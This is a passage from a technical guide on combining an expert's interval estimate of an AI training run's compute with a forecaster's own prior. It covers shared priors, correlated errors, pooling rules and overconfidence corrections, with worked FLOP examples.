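The basic update assumes that the expert's interval is evidence separate from the forecaster's prior. But the interval is usually the expert's conclusion, which already includes a prior. That prior may rest on the same growth trend and comparable models as the forecaster's, in which case the update counts the shared evidence twice.

### The prior inside the interval

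The effect is easiest to see with the probability of a single event. Suppose two analysts each give 80% to the claim that a run used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, derives what a listener should conclude if both started from a probability r and then saw separate evidence. With y and z for the two reported probabilities, the answer is

yz(1 − r) / [yz(1 − r) + (1 − y)(1 − z)r]

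When two analysts each report an 80% chance of a large run, the listener's estimate should depend on where the analysts started. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence that favours a large run, and the listener should go to 94%. If both started at 80%, neither has found anything that changed their estimate, and the listener should stay at 80%.

The same thing happens with intervals. Suppose the constructed expert started from exactly the forecaster's prior, 10²⁶ FLOP within a factor of 31, then studied the model and published 5 × 10²⁶ within a factor of 10. The prior contributed 1.22 of the expert's precision of 2.71, so the evidence contributed the other 1.49. To move the expert to 5 × 10²⁶, the evidence alone must have implied about 1.9 × 10²⁷, within a factor of 22. Counting the prior and this evidence once each gives the expert's own distribution, with an s of 0.608. The basic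 update counts the prior twice, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ with an s of 0.505.

The general correction is to divide by the shared prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, prove that multiplying two people's distributions and dividing by the other person's prior gives the same result as updating on all the evidence, provided that the two bodies of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed. For normal distributions on the log scale, division becomes subtraction. With mₚ and sₚ for the shared prior,

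1/s² = 1/s₀² + 1/sₑ² − 1/sₚ²

m = (m₀/s₀² + mₑ/sₑ² − mₚ/sₚ²) / (1/s₀² + 1/sₑ² − 1/sₚ²)

If the forecaster's view is just the shared prior, the first and third terms cancel, leaving only the expert's. More often, the forecaster has also used separate evidence. Suppose both started from a prior of 10²⁶ FLOP, within a factor of 100, and the forecaster's separate evidence then narrowed this to a factor of 31. The shared precision is 0.68, and the posterior is 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with an s of 0.56.

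The combined estimate can also fall outside the range of the two original estimates. If both people started from 2 × 10²⁵ within a factor of 100, they each revised upwards for different reasons, and the corrected posterior is 5.3 × 10²⁶, slightly above the expert's estimate. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this synergy and criticise averaging for never allowing it. They seem right when the evidence is separate, since two independent reasons to revise upwards justify a larger revision than one.

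The subtraction needs a number that experts rarely publish. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a forecaster who skips the subtraction and multiplies anyway is updating on all the evidence from a starting point equal to the product of both people's priors. In the constructed case, that starting point is 10²⁶ within a factor of 11, although each person actually started with a factor of 31. Pettigrew and Weisberg defend multiplying when the expert's prior contains knowledge the forecaster lacks. For example, an analyst who has estimated fifty training runs may have a useful sense of what is normal. This defence fails if the expert's prior is a published trend line that the forecaster has already used.

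The expert's method gives some indication of which case applies. An estimate that multiplies a reported chip count by a reported duration depends little on any trend. An estimate that fills in unreported inputs with plausible ranges takes those ranges from other AI models of the same period, which probably also inform the forecaster's prior. A supposed shared prior must also be at least as wide as both the expert's and the forecaster's intervals, because evidence never widens an interval in the normal model.

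### The interval as data

The basic update treats the expert's central estimate as data. A more general approach treats the whole interval as data, including its width. For each possible true value, the forecaster estimates how likely the expert was to publish those two endpoints. Philosophers call this supra-Bayesianism. Easwaran and colleagues trace the idea to Winkler (1968) and Morris (1974, 1977), and *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* credits Morris and Lindley (1983).

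Lund and Iyer (2024) work this out for courtrooms in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*. Their invented fingerprint examiner, Bert, reports that his findings are between 100 million and 10 billion times more probable if the print is the suspect's than if it isn't. In base-10 logarithms, this range runs from 8 to 10. Lund and Iyer treat its midpoint, 9, and its width, 2, as a single observation, although other forensic writers had claimed that there is no rational way to use such a range. The listener, Alice, asks how often Bert would report this pair if the print matched, and how often if it didn't.

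Alice has no records of Bert's past reports, so she spreads her expectations widely under both hypotheses, and a midpoint of a billion only about doubles her odds. The width of his range doesn't change her odds, because she has no reason to expect wider ranges under one hypothesis than under the other. Records of Bert's performance on prints of known origin would change both results. In an extension with a second examiner, Carla, Bert reports a ratio of 100 and Carla reports 30. If Alice took both reports at face value and treated them as independent, she would multiply her odds by 3,000. Her own model, which allows for correlation between the two, multiplies them by 4.35.

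A forecaster of compute knows more about the experts than Alice does, but needs the same two ingredients:

f(mₑ, sₑ | t) = f(sₑ | t) × f(mₑ | sₑ, t)

The first factor is the probability that the expert would publish an interval this wide if the truth is t. The second is the probability of this central estimate, given t and the width. The basic update assumes that the first factor is the same for every t and that the second is a normal curve centred on t with standard deviation sₑ, but either assumption can be wrong.

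The width of the interval might carry information about the size of the run. Lund and Iyer give the example of a study of cartridge cases in which examiners answered "inconclusive" for 1% of pairs from the same gun and 34% of pairs from different guns, so an apparently empty answer was fairly strong evidence against a match. Experts on compute may publish wide intervals mainly for secretive developers, who also train the largest models. If each tenfold increase in compute doubled the chance of an interval as wide as the constructed expert's, the posterior median would be 4.6 × 10²⁶ instead of 3.0 × 10²⁶, with the same s.

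The expert's central estimate might not be centred on the truth. An expert who started from the forecaster's prior pulls every estimate towards 10²⁶. With the widths in the example, each order of magnitude by which the truth exceeds 10²⁶ raises the expert's typical estimate by only 0.55 of an order of magnitude. If the run really used 10²⁷ FLOP, the expert would typically publish about 3.5 × 10²⁶. A forecaster who includes this pull in the likelihood treats the published 5 × 10²⁶ as evidence for 1.9 × 10²⁷, combines that with the prior, and arrives at 5 × 10²⁶ with an s of 0.608, the same answer as the subtraction gave. To get this answer, the forecaster doesn't need to know the expert's prior, only how published estimates tend to relate to true values.

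Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, doubts that real people can do any of this, because the listener would need a probability for every report that any expert might make, including reports on subjects the listener had never thought about. He also asks why an ignorant prior should still influence the listener's beliefs after a reliable expert has reported. He proposes instead that the listener adopt the probabilities of experts who deserve deference.

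The first complaint has less force here than in general, because a log-normal model reduces the likelihood to a slope, a scatter and perhaps a bias. Using wide priors partly answers the complaint about ignorant priors. But when the expert has seen all the forecaster's evidence and used it well, even a wide prior deserves no weight, and adopting the expert's distribution is exactly correct. As Roussos accepts, deference fails when two experts disagree, because a forecaster cannot adopt both 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶.

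### Errors that go together

The overlap is often vaguer than a common prior. The expert and the forecaster may have read the same leak, or made the same assumption about utilisation. The error correlation, ρ, summarises all such overlaps in one number. It is zero if knowing the expert's error doesn't help predict the forecaster's, and one if their errors are always in the same direction and in exact proportion.

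The forecaster's prior now counts as one estimate of t with error s₀, and the expert's as another with error sₑ. A weighted average that puts w on the expert has the variance

w²sₑ² + (1 − w)²s₀² + 2w(1 − w)ρs₀sₑ

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this smallest:

w = (s₀² − ρs₀sₑ) / (s₀² + sₑ² − 2ρs₀sₑ)

s² = s₀²sₑ²(1 − ρ²) / (s₀² + sₑ² − 2ρs₀sₑ)

The posterior median is still m₀ + w(mₑ − m₀), and at ρ = 0 the formulas reduce to the basic update. Particle physicists, who often have to combine measurements from a single detector, call the method the best linear unbiased estimate. For the constructed example it gives:

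| ρ | Weight on expert | Weight on prior | Median (FLOP) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | −0.23 | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | −0.63 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 2.07 | −1.07 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.45 |

The prior's weight reaches zero when ρ equals sₑ/s₀, which is 0.67 here. A fully shared prior produces the same correlation. If the expert knows everything the forecaster knows and uses it properly, the covariance of their errors is sₑ², and dividing by s₀sₑ gives sₑ/s₀. The subtraction and correlation formulas therefore give the same result in the case where both apply.

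When ρ is above 0.67, the forecaster's own estimate gets a negative weight. At ρ = 0.9, a forecaster who estimates 10²⁶ and then reads an expert estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ should conclude 1.4 × 10²⁷, which is, surprisingly, higher than both. This happens because when the expert is one order of magnitude too low, the forecaster is on average 0.9 × 0.907/0.608 = 1.34 orders too low. So if the forecaster's figure is below the expert's, most likely both are too low and the forecaster's is further off, which puts the best estimate above the expert's.

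*On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (2014) defends negative weights on the grounds that, when errors are positively correlated, the truth usually lies outside the range between the two estimates, and a method that always stays inside that range will do worse. Before anyone sees the estimates, the chance that the truth lies between them is the arccosine of ρ (in radians) divided by π, which is one half for independent errors, one third at ρ = 0.5 and only 14% at ρ = 0.9.

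The mathematics is sound, but a forecaster of compute should hardly ever act on it. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that ρ must be known accurately once weights turn negative, because the combined uncertainty then depends strongly on it. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) adds that the result is sensitive to the stated uncertainties, so combining highly correlated values may not be sensible. In the example, raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.95 nearly quadruples the median. At ρ = 0.9, if the expert's interval should have been a factor of 31 instead of 10, the median falls from 1.4 × 10²⁷ to 2.2 × 10²⁶. The same change moves the basic update's median only from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 2.2 × 10²⁶.

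There is a further reason for doubt. Suppose the two errors overlap because both people relied on the same figure, and a mistake in that figure shifts both estimates by the same amount. If the shared part has a standard deviation of c, then

ρ = c² / (s₀sₑ)

The shared part can't be larger than the expert's whole error, so c is at most sₑ and ρ is at most sₑ/s₀. A mistake that affects both people equally therefore can't make the prior's weight negative. The weight can be negative only if the mistake moved the forecaster further than the expert, for instance if both used a rumour that the expert partly discounted and the forecaster did not. The forecaster would need to know this had happened to justify a negative weight, and could then correct the prior instead.

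The forecaster can also use the formula for c to choose ρ without guessing. If the expert and the forecaster both used one leaked chip count, accurate within a factor of 3, then c is 0.29 and ρ is only 0.15, which raises the posterior median to 3.2 × 10²⁶. A ρ of 0.5 requires a shared error of a factor of 7 in either direction. That would be most of the expert's factor of 10 error, so the two would have worked from largely the same material.

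When the overlap is unknown, assuming a higher ρ is more cautious only up to a point. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) shows that whenever a weight is negative, more correlation makes the combined error smaller. In the table, s peaks at ρ = 0.67 and then falls. A forecaster who suspects heavy overlap but can't measure it should therefore set ρ to 0.67, which means using the expert's distribution as it stands.

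### Weights nearer 1/s

Some forecasters deal with dependence by making the weights more equal. In *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, a chapter of course notes, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan derive weights proportional to 1/s² for independent errors but call them a bit too aggressive, mainly because most errors aren't independent in practice. They prefer weights closer to 1/s. Using 1/s in the constructed example lowers the expert's weight from 69% to 60% and the median to 2.6 × 10²⁶.

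They also say they aren't confident in this preference, since under some assumptions dependent errors call for even more weight on the narrower estimate. With two estimates, their doubt is justified. The expert's weight rises with ρ throughout the table above, and the narrower estimate gains weight in the same way for any pair of unequal widths. Correlation between the expert and the forecaster is therefore a reason to move away from 1/s and give the expert more weight.

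The preference for weights of 1/s makes more sense with several experts. Suppose a second expert copies the first expert's interval and publishes it. Weighting all three estimates by 1/s² gives the forecaster's prior 18% of the total weight, when it should still get 31%. Weighting by 1/s gives it 25%, which is closer. The exact solution, which Steinhardt and Jagadeesan also give, is to invert the matrix of covariances between all the errors, sum each row of the inverse to get that estimate's weight, and scale the weights to sum to one. Two nearly identical expert estimates then share roughly the weight of one.

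Softer weights also add little error when they are not the best choice. If the errors in the example are independent, weights of 1/s give an average whose error has a standard deviation of 0.51, compared with 0.505 for the best possible weights. At ρ = 0.5, the standard deviations are 0.63 and 0.60. A forecaster who distrusts the stated widths more than the independence assumption could reasonably accept that increase in error.

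### Three ways of pooling

All the methods so far involve estimating what evidence the expert's interval is based on. Pooling rules skip this step and combine the two curves with a fixed formula. Three such rules are common, and each produces a different kind of error.

**Multiplying the densities** is the same as the basic update. Pettigrew and Weisberg use a coin to show its appeal. Two people start with no idea of the coin's bias. Each flips it 20 times in private, and one gets 5 heads while the other gets 15. Together they have seen 20 heads in 40 flips, so they should be fairly sure the coin is close to unbiased. Multiplying their densities gives a single peak at 50%, while averaging them gives peaks near 25% and 75%, with little probability in between.

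This works because both began with a flat prior and saw different flips. For compute, whether a prior is flat depends on the scale. Multiplying the example's densities over FLOP, instead of over the logarithm of FLOP, gives a median of 7.9 × 10²⁵, which is lower than either estimate. This calculation assumes that the expert began with equal probability for every extra FLOP, so that a run between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ was ten times as likely as one between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. An expert who started with that prior and still ended at 5 × 10²⁶ must have seen evidence for a much smaller run. Hardly anyone starts with that prior, so the log scale is the right one for the multiplication.

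**The logarithmic pool** also multiplies the densities, but it first raises each one to a power, with the powers summing to one. For normal curves, this averages the precisions instead of adding them as the basic update does. With equal powers of one half, the example's median is still 3.0 × 10²⁶, but s is 0.71 and the 90% interval extends a factor of 15 either side of the median. If two people hold identical distributions, the pool returns that same distribution, whereas the basic update returns a narrower one.

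The pool's best-known property is external Bayesianity: when everyone receives the same new evidence, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards. In *Combining probability distributions*, de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021) prove this in a few lines. The new likelihood appears in every density, raised to powers that sum to one, so the product contains it exactly once. They credit Genest and colleagues (1984) with showing that no other pooling rule has this property.

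Suppose a leaked document points to 10²⁷ FLOP, within a factor of 3. The logarithmic pool gives 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with an s of 0.27, whether the two people update on the leak before or after pooling. If both read the leak first and their densities were then multiplied, s would be 0.19, because the leak would be counted twice, as if it were two independent leaks.

Changing the scale doesn't affect the logarithmic pool either, as a commenter on the forum post *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* proves, so pooling over FLOP and over its logarithm gives the same result. The post itself is about merging outcomes, which does change the result. In the example, the forecaster gives a 14% probability to a run above 10²⁷ FLOP and the expert gives 31%. Pooling their full distributions gives 23%, but pooling only those two probabilities by the same rule gives 21%. The gap is small here, but it can be large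 when the two disagree about how probability is spread within the merged outcomes. Forecasters interested in a threshold should pool the full distributions first, then read off the probability.

**The linear pool** averages the densities themselves. The result is a mixture: with probability one half the truth comes from the forecaster's distribution, and with probability one half from the expert's. Its mean on the log scale is the plain average, 26.35. The variance, in the formula that Steinhardt and Jagadeesan use to combine intervals, is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means:

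s² = (s₀² + sₑ²)/2 + (mₑ − m₀)²/4

This gives an s of 0.85. Because of the second term, the linear pool is the only one of the three rules whose width depends on how much the two estimates disagree. Its median in the example is 2.6 × 10²⁶, the same as the average with 1/s weights, because the median of an equal mixture of two normal curves always equals that average.

Steinhardt and Jagadeesan also offer a shortcut that keeps the skew and works directly on the published ends. With μ for a central value and aᵢ and bᵢ for the lower and upper ends of each of the n intervals, the combined interval runs from

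μ − √(Σ(μ − aᵢ)²/n) to μ + √(Σ(bᵢ − μ)²/n)

Applying the shortcut to the logarithms of the two 90% intervals, with μ = 26.35, gives 9.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The exact 90% interval of the mixture is 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the shortcut is good enough for rough work.

In the linear pool, the probability of any event is the simple average of the two individual probabilities. The chance of a run above 10²⁷ is 22% whether the forecaster averages the whole curves or only the two probabilities for that event. The method has few other theoretical advantages. Easwaran and colleagues list several faults, including that the result depends on whether people average before or after updating on new evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a worse one, from Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995). Suppose someone would adopt either expert's probability on hearing it alone, and plans to average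 the two on hearing both. To be consistent, this person must be certain that the experts will never disagree.

*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* objects that an equal-weight linear pool has no clear meaning as anyone's belief, but in the paper's own test the pool outperformed every individual expert. The test used 11 engineers and academics who answered 11 questions about dams. On a logarithmic score where higher is better, the pool got −1.70 and the best individual −2.78. The paper's Bayesian model, which treats the experts' percentiles as data and allows for errors shared by experts of the same type, got −0.68. The individuals were badly overconfident, and the pool probably did better largely because its distributions were wider.

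The choice between multiplication and the logarithmic pool depends on how much evidence the expert and the forecaster share. Weatherson studies this with jars of ten marbles, one of them marked. Two experts inspect a jar in turn, and each reports the probability that the marked marble is white. Between the inspections, someone replaces some of the other nine marbles. If both experts report 70%, the listener should stay at 70% if no marbles were replaced and go to 84% if all nine were. Between these extremes, the exact answer rises almost linearly with the number replaced, so Weatherson suggests taking a weighted average of the two, with weights based on a guess at the share of evidence that is independent.

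His formula applies to a single probability, but the idea extends to whole curves. In the constructed example, both extremes have the same median, so the guess about how much evidence is shared affects only the width. With half the evidence shared, the averaged curve has an s of 0.62. The method treats the two people as equals, which suits two analysts with similar access better than an amateur and a specialist.

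Multiplication is thus defensible when the expert's interval reflects separate evidence and little else, and the logarithmic pool when two comparable people have read the same material differently. The linear pool suits a forecaster who thinks that one of the two views is simply wrong and can't tell which. (The case of an expert who may be unreliable gets its own mixture, with weights that the data can change.)

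### The answers side by side

The table shows the result of applying each treatment to the same two inputs: a prior of 10²⁶ within a factor of 31, and an expert estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ within a factor of 10.

| Treatment | Median (FLOP) | s | Chance above 10²⁷ | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic update, or multiplied densities | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.50 | 15% | Separate evidence, no prior inside the interval |
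| Shared prior subtracted, fully shared | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.61 | 31% | The expert started from the forecaster's prior |
| Shared prior subtracted, partly shared | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.56 | 23% | Both started from 10²⁶ within a factor of 100 |
| Correlated errors, ρ = 0.5 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.60 | 25% | A shared error of about a factor of 7 |
| Correlated errors, ρ = 0.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.54 | 60% | A shared error that moved the forecaster further than the expert |
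| Weights of 1/s | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.51 | 13% | Separate evidence, with some distrust of the stated widths |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.71 | 23% | Two comparable people reading the same evidence |
| Halfway between multiplying and the logarithmic pool | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.62 | 19% | Comparable people with half their evidence in common |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.85 | 22% | One of the two views is right, and nobody knows which |

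## Correcting stated intervals with track records

All the treatments compared so far take the expert's factor of 10 at face value. But people who publish 90% intervals usually make them too narrow, a tendency psychologists call overconfidence. A forecaster who has past intervals and their outcomes can estimate how much wider those intervals should have been and widen the next one accordingly.

### How often 90% intervals contain the truth

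*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that 90% intervals in laboratory studies typically contain the truth 30% to 60% of the time. Most of these studies ask undergraduates about things they know little about, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant, so one might expect professionals to do better in their own field.

Experts' intervals mostly contain the true value less often than stated. The same paper reviews a study of advertising, petroleum and money-management professionals whose 90% and 95% intervals contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time, and another of currency forecasters whose 90% intervals did so 40% to 56% of the time. Auditors estimating account balances did much better, with 98% intervals that were right 93% of the time, but the experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers.

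McKenzie and colleagues also compared experts with novices. They gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the industry, so each group was expert on one half. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects cancelled out. An expert's interval is therefore still more informative than a novice's, although it needs about as much correction.

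The largest collection of professional intervals comes from panels that use the "classical model", developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses 49 such studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts fail a statistical test, at the 5% level, of whether their percentiles match the outcomes.

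In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) use 6,761 forecasts from the same studies to show that the true values cluster in the experts' lowest and highest percentiles. They print the full results for a panel of 20 ice-sheet specialists who each answered 16 questions. Between 54% and 60% of those 320 intervals contained the true value, depending on how one counts values that round to the edge of an interval. The worst expert's intervals contained the true value three or four times out of 16, and the best expert's did so 14 or 15 times.

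### What a hit rate implies

A stated s is multiplied by the widening factor, k, to correct for overconfidence. If errors are unbiased and normal on the log scale, k can be calculated from the hit rate. For example, if only half of the true values fall inside the stated 90% intervals, the ends of those intervals are 0.674 real standard deviations from the middle, because that range contains half of a normal distribution. The ends are also 1.645 stated standard deviations from the middle, so the real s is 1.645/0.674 ≈ 2.4 times the stated one.

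The next table applies this to the constructed example.

| Hit rate of 90% intervals | k | The expert's factor of 10 becomes | Weight on expert | Posterior median (FLOP) | Posterior s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 10 | 69% | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 20 | 57% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.60 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 40 | 46% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.66 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 100 | 36% | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.73 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 250 | 28% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.77 |
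| 40% | 3.1 | 1,300 | 19% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.82 |

At a 50% hit rate, the posterior median falls by almost half, and the 90% interval widens from a factor of 6.8 on either side of the median to a factor of 18. The chance of a run above 10²⁷ FLOP stays at 15% because the wider spread offsets the lower median. A forecaster who only cares about that threshold could skip the correction in this case, but not in general.

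### Estimating bias and k from past cases

A hit rate ignores how far the misses missed. A better method uses the size of each error. For each past case, with central estimate X, true value T and stated s, compute

u = (log₁₀ X − log₁₀ T) / s

The average of the u's measures bias in units of the stated s, and is positive if the expert's estimates are too high on average. The root mean square of the u's (the square root of the average of u²) estimates k. An honest and unbiased expert would have an average near zero and a root mean square near one.

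Suppose the constructed expert has published eight earlier estimates for which the truth later came out:

| Estimate (FLOP) | Stated 90% interval | Truth (FLOP) | Logged error | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁴ | factor of 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | −0.18 | −0.61 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | factor of 10 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 1 × 10²⁵ | factor of 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.46 | 1.57 |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | factor of 10 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.12 | 1.85 |
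| 3 × 10²⁵ | factor of 10 | 6 × 10²⁶ | −1.30 | −2.14 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | factor of 3 | 5 × 10²³ | 0.90 | 3.11 |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | factor of 31 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | factor of 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | −0.70 | −2.41 |

The average u is 0.31. Taken literally, the expert's estimates run high by 0.31 × 0.608 = 0.19 orders of magnitude, and the forecaster should lower 5 × 10²⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ before updating. But the standard error of that average is 0.68, so the record gives no good reason to think the expert is biased at all, and most forecasters would leave the median alone. (A forecaster who does correct for bias should measure k by the spread of the u's around their average. Otherwise the bias counts twice.)

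The root mean square, k, is 1.84, which gives a posterior median of 1.9 × 10²⁶ with an s of 0.70. Four hits out of eight would have suggested a k of 2.4. The estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ accounts for over a third of the sum of squares, and without it k would be 1.57.

Such a short record leaves k very uncertain. If the errors are normal with a mean of zero, the sum of u² divided by the true k² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per case, which gives a range for k. The next table uses a hypothetical estimate of 2.4 from the record.

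| Past cases | 90% range for k | Posterior median across that range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 to 5.0 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 20 | 1.9 to 3.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 | 2.2 to 2.7 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

Counting hits is less efficient, since ten hits in 20 cases would only narrow k to between about 1.6 and 4.2. The posterior median is less sensitive than k because the prior limits how far the median can fall, and even five cases determine it to within a factor of two.

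These ranges assume independent cases, but experts who answer the same question tend to miss together. On one ice-sheet question, only five of the 20 intervals contained the truth, while on another at least 16 did. For estimating a typical k, the 320 intervals are probably equivalent to much closer to 16 independent cases than to 320.

With a short record, it makes sense to borrow from other experts. A rough way is to start from a typical factor, k₀, and treat it as if it came from n₀ earlier cases:

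k² = (n₀k₀² + Σu²) / (n₀ + n)

With a k₀ of 2, worth ten cases, the eight estimates above give a k of 1.9.

### Clemen and Lichtendahl's model

Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, do this borrowing formally. They credit Shlyakhter (1994) with an earlier "inflation factor", essentially the k used here, which he applied equally to all experts. Their own model gives each expert three multipliers: β for the stated median, α_L for the distance from the median to the lower end, and α_U for the distance from the median to the upper end. All three equal one for an expert who needs no correction. The model spreads probability evenly between the corrected percentiles and adds exponential tails outside them. Applying Bayes' rule to past answers and outcomes then gives a distribution for the three multipliers.

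The data come from a classical-model study of the risk that space debris poses to crewed spaceflight. Seven experts estimated how many radar-tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. Expert 3's 90% intervals missed the actual number in 18 of those years, when two or three misses would be normal. This expert's fitted medians were 0.41 for β, 2.07 for α_L and 7.73 for α_U, so the stated medians were about 2.5 times too high and the upper ends of the intervals were far too close to the stated medians. For a 27th year, Expert 3 gave percentiles of 572, 712 and 865, and the model replaced them with 2, 335 and 1,490.

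In the fuller version, the experts' multipliers come from a common population, so each expert's record informs the correction for the others. The model can also correct the percentiles of an expert with no record. If a new expert in this field gave 400, 450 and 500, the corrected percentiles would be 38, 417 and 1,202. Clemen and Lichtendahl prefer this version, but they don't report testing either version on outcomes left out of the fit.

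The multipliers work on the ordinary scale, so a corrected lower end can fall below zero, and the model then moves any probability below zero to zero itself. For compute, the same three corrections would work better on logarithms. β would become a shift, and the two α's would become separate widening factors below and above the median.

Expert 3's answers also show that the simple estimate of k can be very unreliable. The hit rate of 31% implies a k of 4.2, but the root mean square of the logged errors gives about 12. Nearly half of the sum of squares comes from two years in which the expert estimated that 375 and 415 objects entered orbit, when the actual counts were 12 and 20. When the two methods disagree this much, the errors aren't normal on the log scale, and a thick-tailed distribution may describe them better than a normal distribution of any width. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*,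 likewise describes experts' percentage errors as very fat-tailed.

### The Maryland collections

Ali Mosleh, who helped introduce the multiplicative error model, later supervised work at the University of Maryland that fitted it to large collections of estimates. Forrester (2005), in *The Quality of Expert Judgment*, gathered published cases and found the resulting Bayesian corrections "moderately effective". The corrections still left a wide range of possible values because the errors varied so much.

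Shirazi extended this to 1,922 estimates from more than 60 disciplines, including benzene exposure, Kansas crop yields, hotel occupancy and hog prices. The estimates are single numbers without intervals, so they show how far experts miss but not how overconfident they are. The ratio of estimate to truth had a median of 1.0, a mean of 1.2 and a maximum of 21. He lists the nine distributions that fit these ratios best. The log-normal ranks ninth, behind several with thicker tails, but he chose it mainly because it is flexible and easy to use.

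He then tested two corrections. The first used errors from the same case study and brought an average of 77% of estimates closer to the truth across 28 cases. Most of the individual percentages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that many of the tests involved only about seven estimates. The second used one generic error distribution for every field and improved 50% or 52% of estimates, depending on whether he took the posterior's mean or its median. These percentages don't measure how much the estimates improved.

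The generic result may look worse than it should because the correction used the wrong median. The fitted curve was a log-normal shifted down by 0.24, which puts its median at 1.03, in line with the data. The correction left out the shift and used a median of 1.27, so it lowered every estimate by a fifth to remove a bias that the typical estimate didn't have.

Mosleh and Feldman (2016), in *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, took percentiles directly from the errors instead of fitting a curve. They combined Maryland's data with an earlier set of classical-model panels, giving 6,635 predictions, and weighted the predictions so that each subject counted equally. For physical quantities, the truth lay between 0.339 and 3.45 times the estimate in 80% of cases, and between 0.165 and 9.84 times in 90%. Experts estimating probabilities and frequencies did much worse,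 with a 90% range of 0.02 to 36 times the estimate.

The 80% range for physical quantities implies an s of 0.39, and the 90% range implies an s of 0.54. The two values would be equal if the errors were log-normal, so these errors also have thicker tails than a log-normal distribution.

### Whether to multiply

The widening factor of 2.4 seems too large for an expert whose interval is already wide. The constructed expert's s of 0.61 is slightly larger than the 0.54 that describes errors across the whole collection of physical quantities. Multiplying it by 2.4 stretches the interval to a factor of 250 either way, yet Mosleh and Feldman found that only 8% of estimates of physical quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The same correction widens a claimed factor of 2.5 to a factor of 9, which is far more believable.

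Overconfidence may consist largely of sources of error that experts overlook, and these needn't grow in proportion to the errors they admit. In that case the forecaster should add variance instead of multiplying:

s² = sₑ² + c²

Setting c to 0.53 gives the expert who claimed a factor of 2.5 the same correction as before. The constructed expert's interval then widens only to a factor of 21. The posterior has a median of 2.5 × 10²⁶ and an s of 0.60, compared with 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 0.77.

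A track record with intervals of different widths can help decide between multiplying and adding. If multiplying is right, the u's should be about equally large for narrow and wide intervals. In the constructed record, their root mean square is 2.1 for the four intervals with a factor of 3, 1.7 for the three with a factor of 10, and 0.4 for the one with a factor of 31. This decline favours adding, although eight cases are too few to settle the question.

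However, experts give wide intervals when they know little, and a secret training run may be harder to estimate than most things in these collections. Errors on a hard question could therefore exceed the average over easy and hard ones. Without a record of comparably wide intervals, a k of 2.4 is probably too large for an expert who has already stated an uncertainty of a factor of 10, but some correction is still needed.

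### Whether a correction carries over

A compute forecaster will usually have to take k from another field, because developers seldom reveal the figures needed to score estimates of compute. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about five thousand 90% intervals from an earlier version of Cooke's database and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. Shirazi cites research showing that weather forecasters are well calibrated, while financial analysts greatly overestimate growth in company earnings. Both groups forecast for a living, but weather forecasters get feedback sooner, by the next day.

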